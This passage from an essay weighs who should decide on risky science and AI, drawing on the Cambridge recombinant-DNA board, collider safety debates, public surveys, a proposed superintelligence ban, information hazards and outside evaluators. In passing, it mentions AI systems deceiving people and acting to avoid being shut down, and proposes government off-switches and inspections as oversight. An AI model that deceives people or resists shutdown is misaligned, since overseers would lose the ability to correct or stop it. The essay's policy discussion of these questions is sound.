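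The board's decision is good evidence that ordinary people can decide sensibly about frightening science. It is less reassuring about AI, because the danger in that case turned out to be small. Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated it. The board could also take its time, since no foreign rival was about to overtake Harvard.

In 1999, after press reports that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a black hole, the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to study the danger. The committee focused mainly on "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. It argued that cosmic rays had hit the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Another group, at the CERN laboratory in Europe, put the chance of disaster at no more than two in 100 million and called this limit safe.

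The physicist Adrian Kent objected that, with six billion people alive, this still allowed 120 expected deaths, and that no one would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to agree in advance on a far lower limit. The collider wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the true risk could have been far below the physicists' upper limit. But Kent's objection shows that physicists can calculate a probability without having any special authority to say how much risk is acceptable. Brookhaven's committee seems to have accepted this, because it declined to say in the final version of its report what risk would be acceptable.

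AI researchers are in a worse position to decide alone. Their median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome is almost 17,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is rough because their estimate comes from a survey, while Compton's limit came with a physical calculation, but no reasonable correction would make the two numbers close. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that he might accept up to a 2% risk if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. That risk amounts to an expected loss of 160 million lives, and many of the people exposed to it may care less about those questions than he does.

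### Ignorant voters and blunt laws

Most people know little about AI, and their mistakes would affect everyone else. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent political decisions, so a majority has no right to impose an ignorant one. His argument is a serious objection to comparing a vote with medical consent, since a patient who refuses treatment mostly risks her own life. But it also applies to companies. Anthropic's head of alignment science said in September 2026 that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, so a company can hardly claim that competence entitles it to decide for everyone.

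The Bryson Gillette survey also gives little support to the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it. The survey tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 79% of those with high scores considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. Low scorers were the only group whose first choice was to let technology companies decide.

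The survey's knowledge test partly measured attention to danger, because some questions were about whether AI can deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, and someone who follows bad news about AI would do well on those. People who called themselves advanced or expert users were also more open to unrestricted development than the public as a whole. The survey shows that fear of AI is different from ignorance about it, but it doesn't show that learning more would frighten everyone.

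Most people don't want to settle the technical questions themselves. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, they favoured international scientific bodies, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with companies in fourth place. So the public's right to decide could mostly mean a right to choose and replace the decision-makers.

A well-informed public can still get a clumsy law, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues from the text of the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill would ban any system with a "precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first such characteristic it lists is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description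 the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly, including systems that match human performance across a wide range of tasks, not only those that exceed it. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs, but a court would apply the bill's text rather than his statements about it.

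This is the kind of premature or heavy-handed law that some funders feared publicity would produce, but it is a first draft with little chance of passing. By November Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that improves itself, which he thought some Republicans might support. The bills that Hashim and colleagues describe are also narrower. Legislators can correct a bad draft when they have time, so blunt regulation may be most likely if the public ignores the subject until an accident happens and then demands a law immediately.

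### Research driven underground

A ban might also move dangerous research out of sight. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme while countries that obeyed the treaty disarmed. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, and outsiders learned how large it was only after some of its scientists defected.

AI development should be easier to monitor than work on germs. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres and specialised chips that few companies make, and inspectors could count both. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, so a dangerous project could eventually fit in an ordinary building. As a fallback, MIRI proposed that governments build an "off switch" in advance, with the legal and technical means to shut down a project if they later decide to. That would be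 useful even to people who oppose a ban today.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their warnings were another attempt at regulatory capture. A company that slows alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so refusing wouldn't prove bad faith. But it is fair to doubt a promise that a company can make without giving anything up.

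### True information that does harm

Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to define existential risk, also explained why some knowledge should stay private. In a 2011 paper he defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic code of a lethal virus is one example. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, because people can learn from it where to look. Constantly discussing a fact that anyone could find may also alert someone who would otherwise have missed it.

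Officials who were trying to warn the public about biological weapons also drew al-Qaeda's attention to them. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

This is a good argument for withholding some information about AI. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. If that is true, publishing the evidence might have shortened the time left for safety research. But when the evidence is withheld, the public has to accept a conclusion from a company with commercial reasons for secrecy, without seeing what supports it.

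Bostrom's point is a much weaker argument against telling people that the danger exists, because saying "AI might kill everyone" doesn't explain how to build dangerous AI. The warning may once have drawn ambitious people into the field, as earlier warnings apparently did. But by 2026 every large technology company and government had heard the idea, which Bostrom had put in a bestselling book.

Outside evaluators could check secret evidence and publish their judgement of it, which would take account of both the hazard and the public's claim to know. Amodei has proposed giving such evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, so that they can watch safety work almost as employees do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. To satisfy the argument from rights, though, the evaluators would have to answer to an elected government and not only to the company that lets them in.

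### Whether the study of existential risk is undemocratic

In their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk", existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge argued against an assumption behind all this, that experts can study the danger neutrally and then hand their findings to the public. They wrote that the field's leading thinkers mostly shared an unusual set of beliefs about technology, ethics and the very long-term future, and had built those beliefs into the definition of the problem.

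Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential for desirable development, as well as extinction. By that definition, a peaceful world that chose never to build advanced technology might be an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people lived in it happily. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. MIRI also wants to halt its development, but has said that never building it would be an enormous tragedy. Whether it would be a tragedy depends on what people want from the future, and AI researchers have no special authority on that.

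Cremer and Kemp also worried that people who think almost any sacrifice is justified to protect trillions of future lives might be drawn to extreme measures, such as constant surveillance of everyone. They wanted the field to include a wider range of people and theories. They also wanted the public to have more say in which risks to study and which to accept, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. The Cambridge board of 1976 worked much like a citizens' assembly.

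The criticism has limits. Whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers is a question of fact, and a majority can be wrong about it. A small group may also notice a danger early because its members are unusual. People with no interest in the far future can still object to dying in 2035, so the case for studying extinction doesn't depend on Bostrom's ethics.

But the complaint applies directly to the research-only position. If experts choose what counts as a catastrophe, how much risk is tolerable and which remedies to consider, they have made political decisions before the public hears anything. They also have to please the few donors who pay for most of the work. Cremer and Kemp said that they had lost friends and collaborators over their paper, and that one disagreement was about whether publishing it would put off funders.
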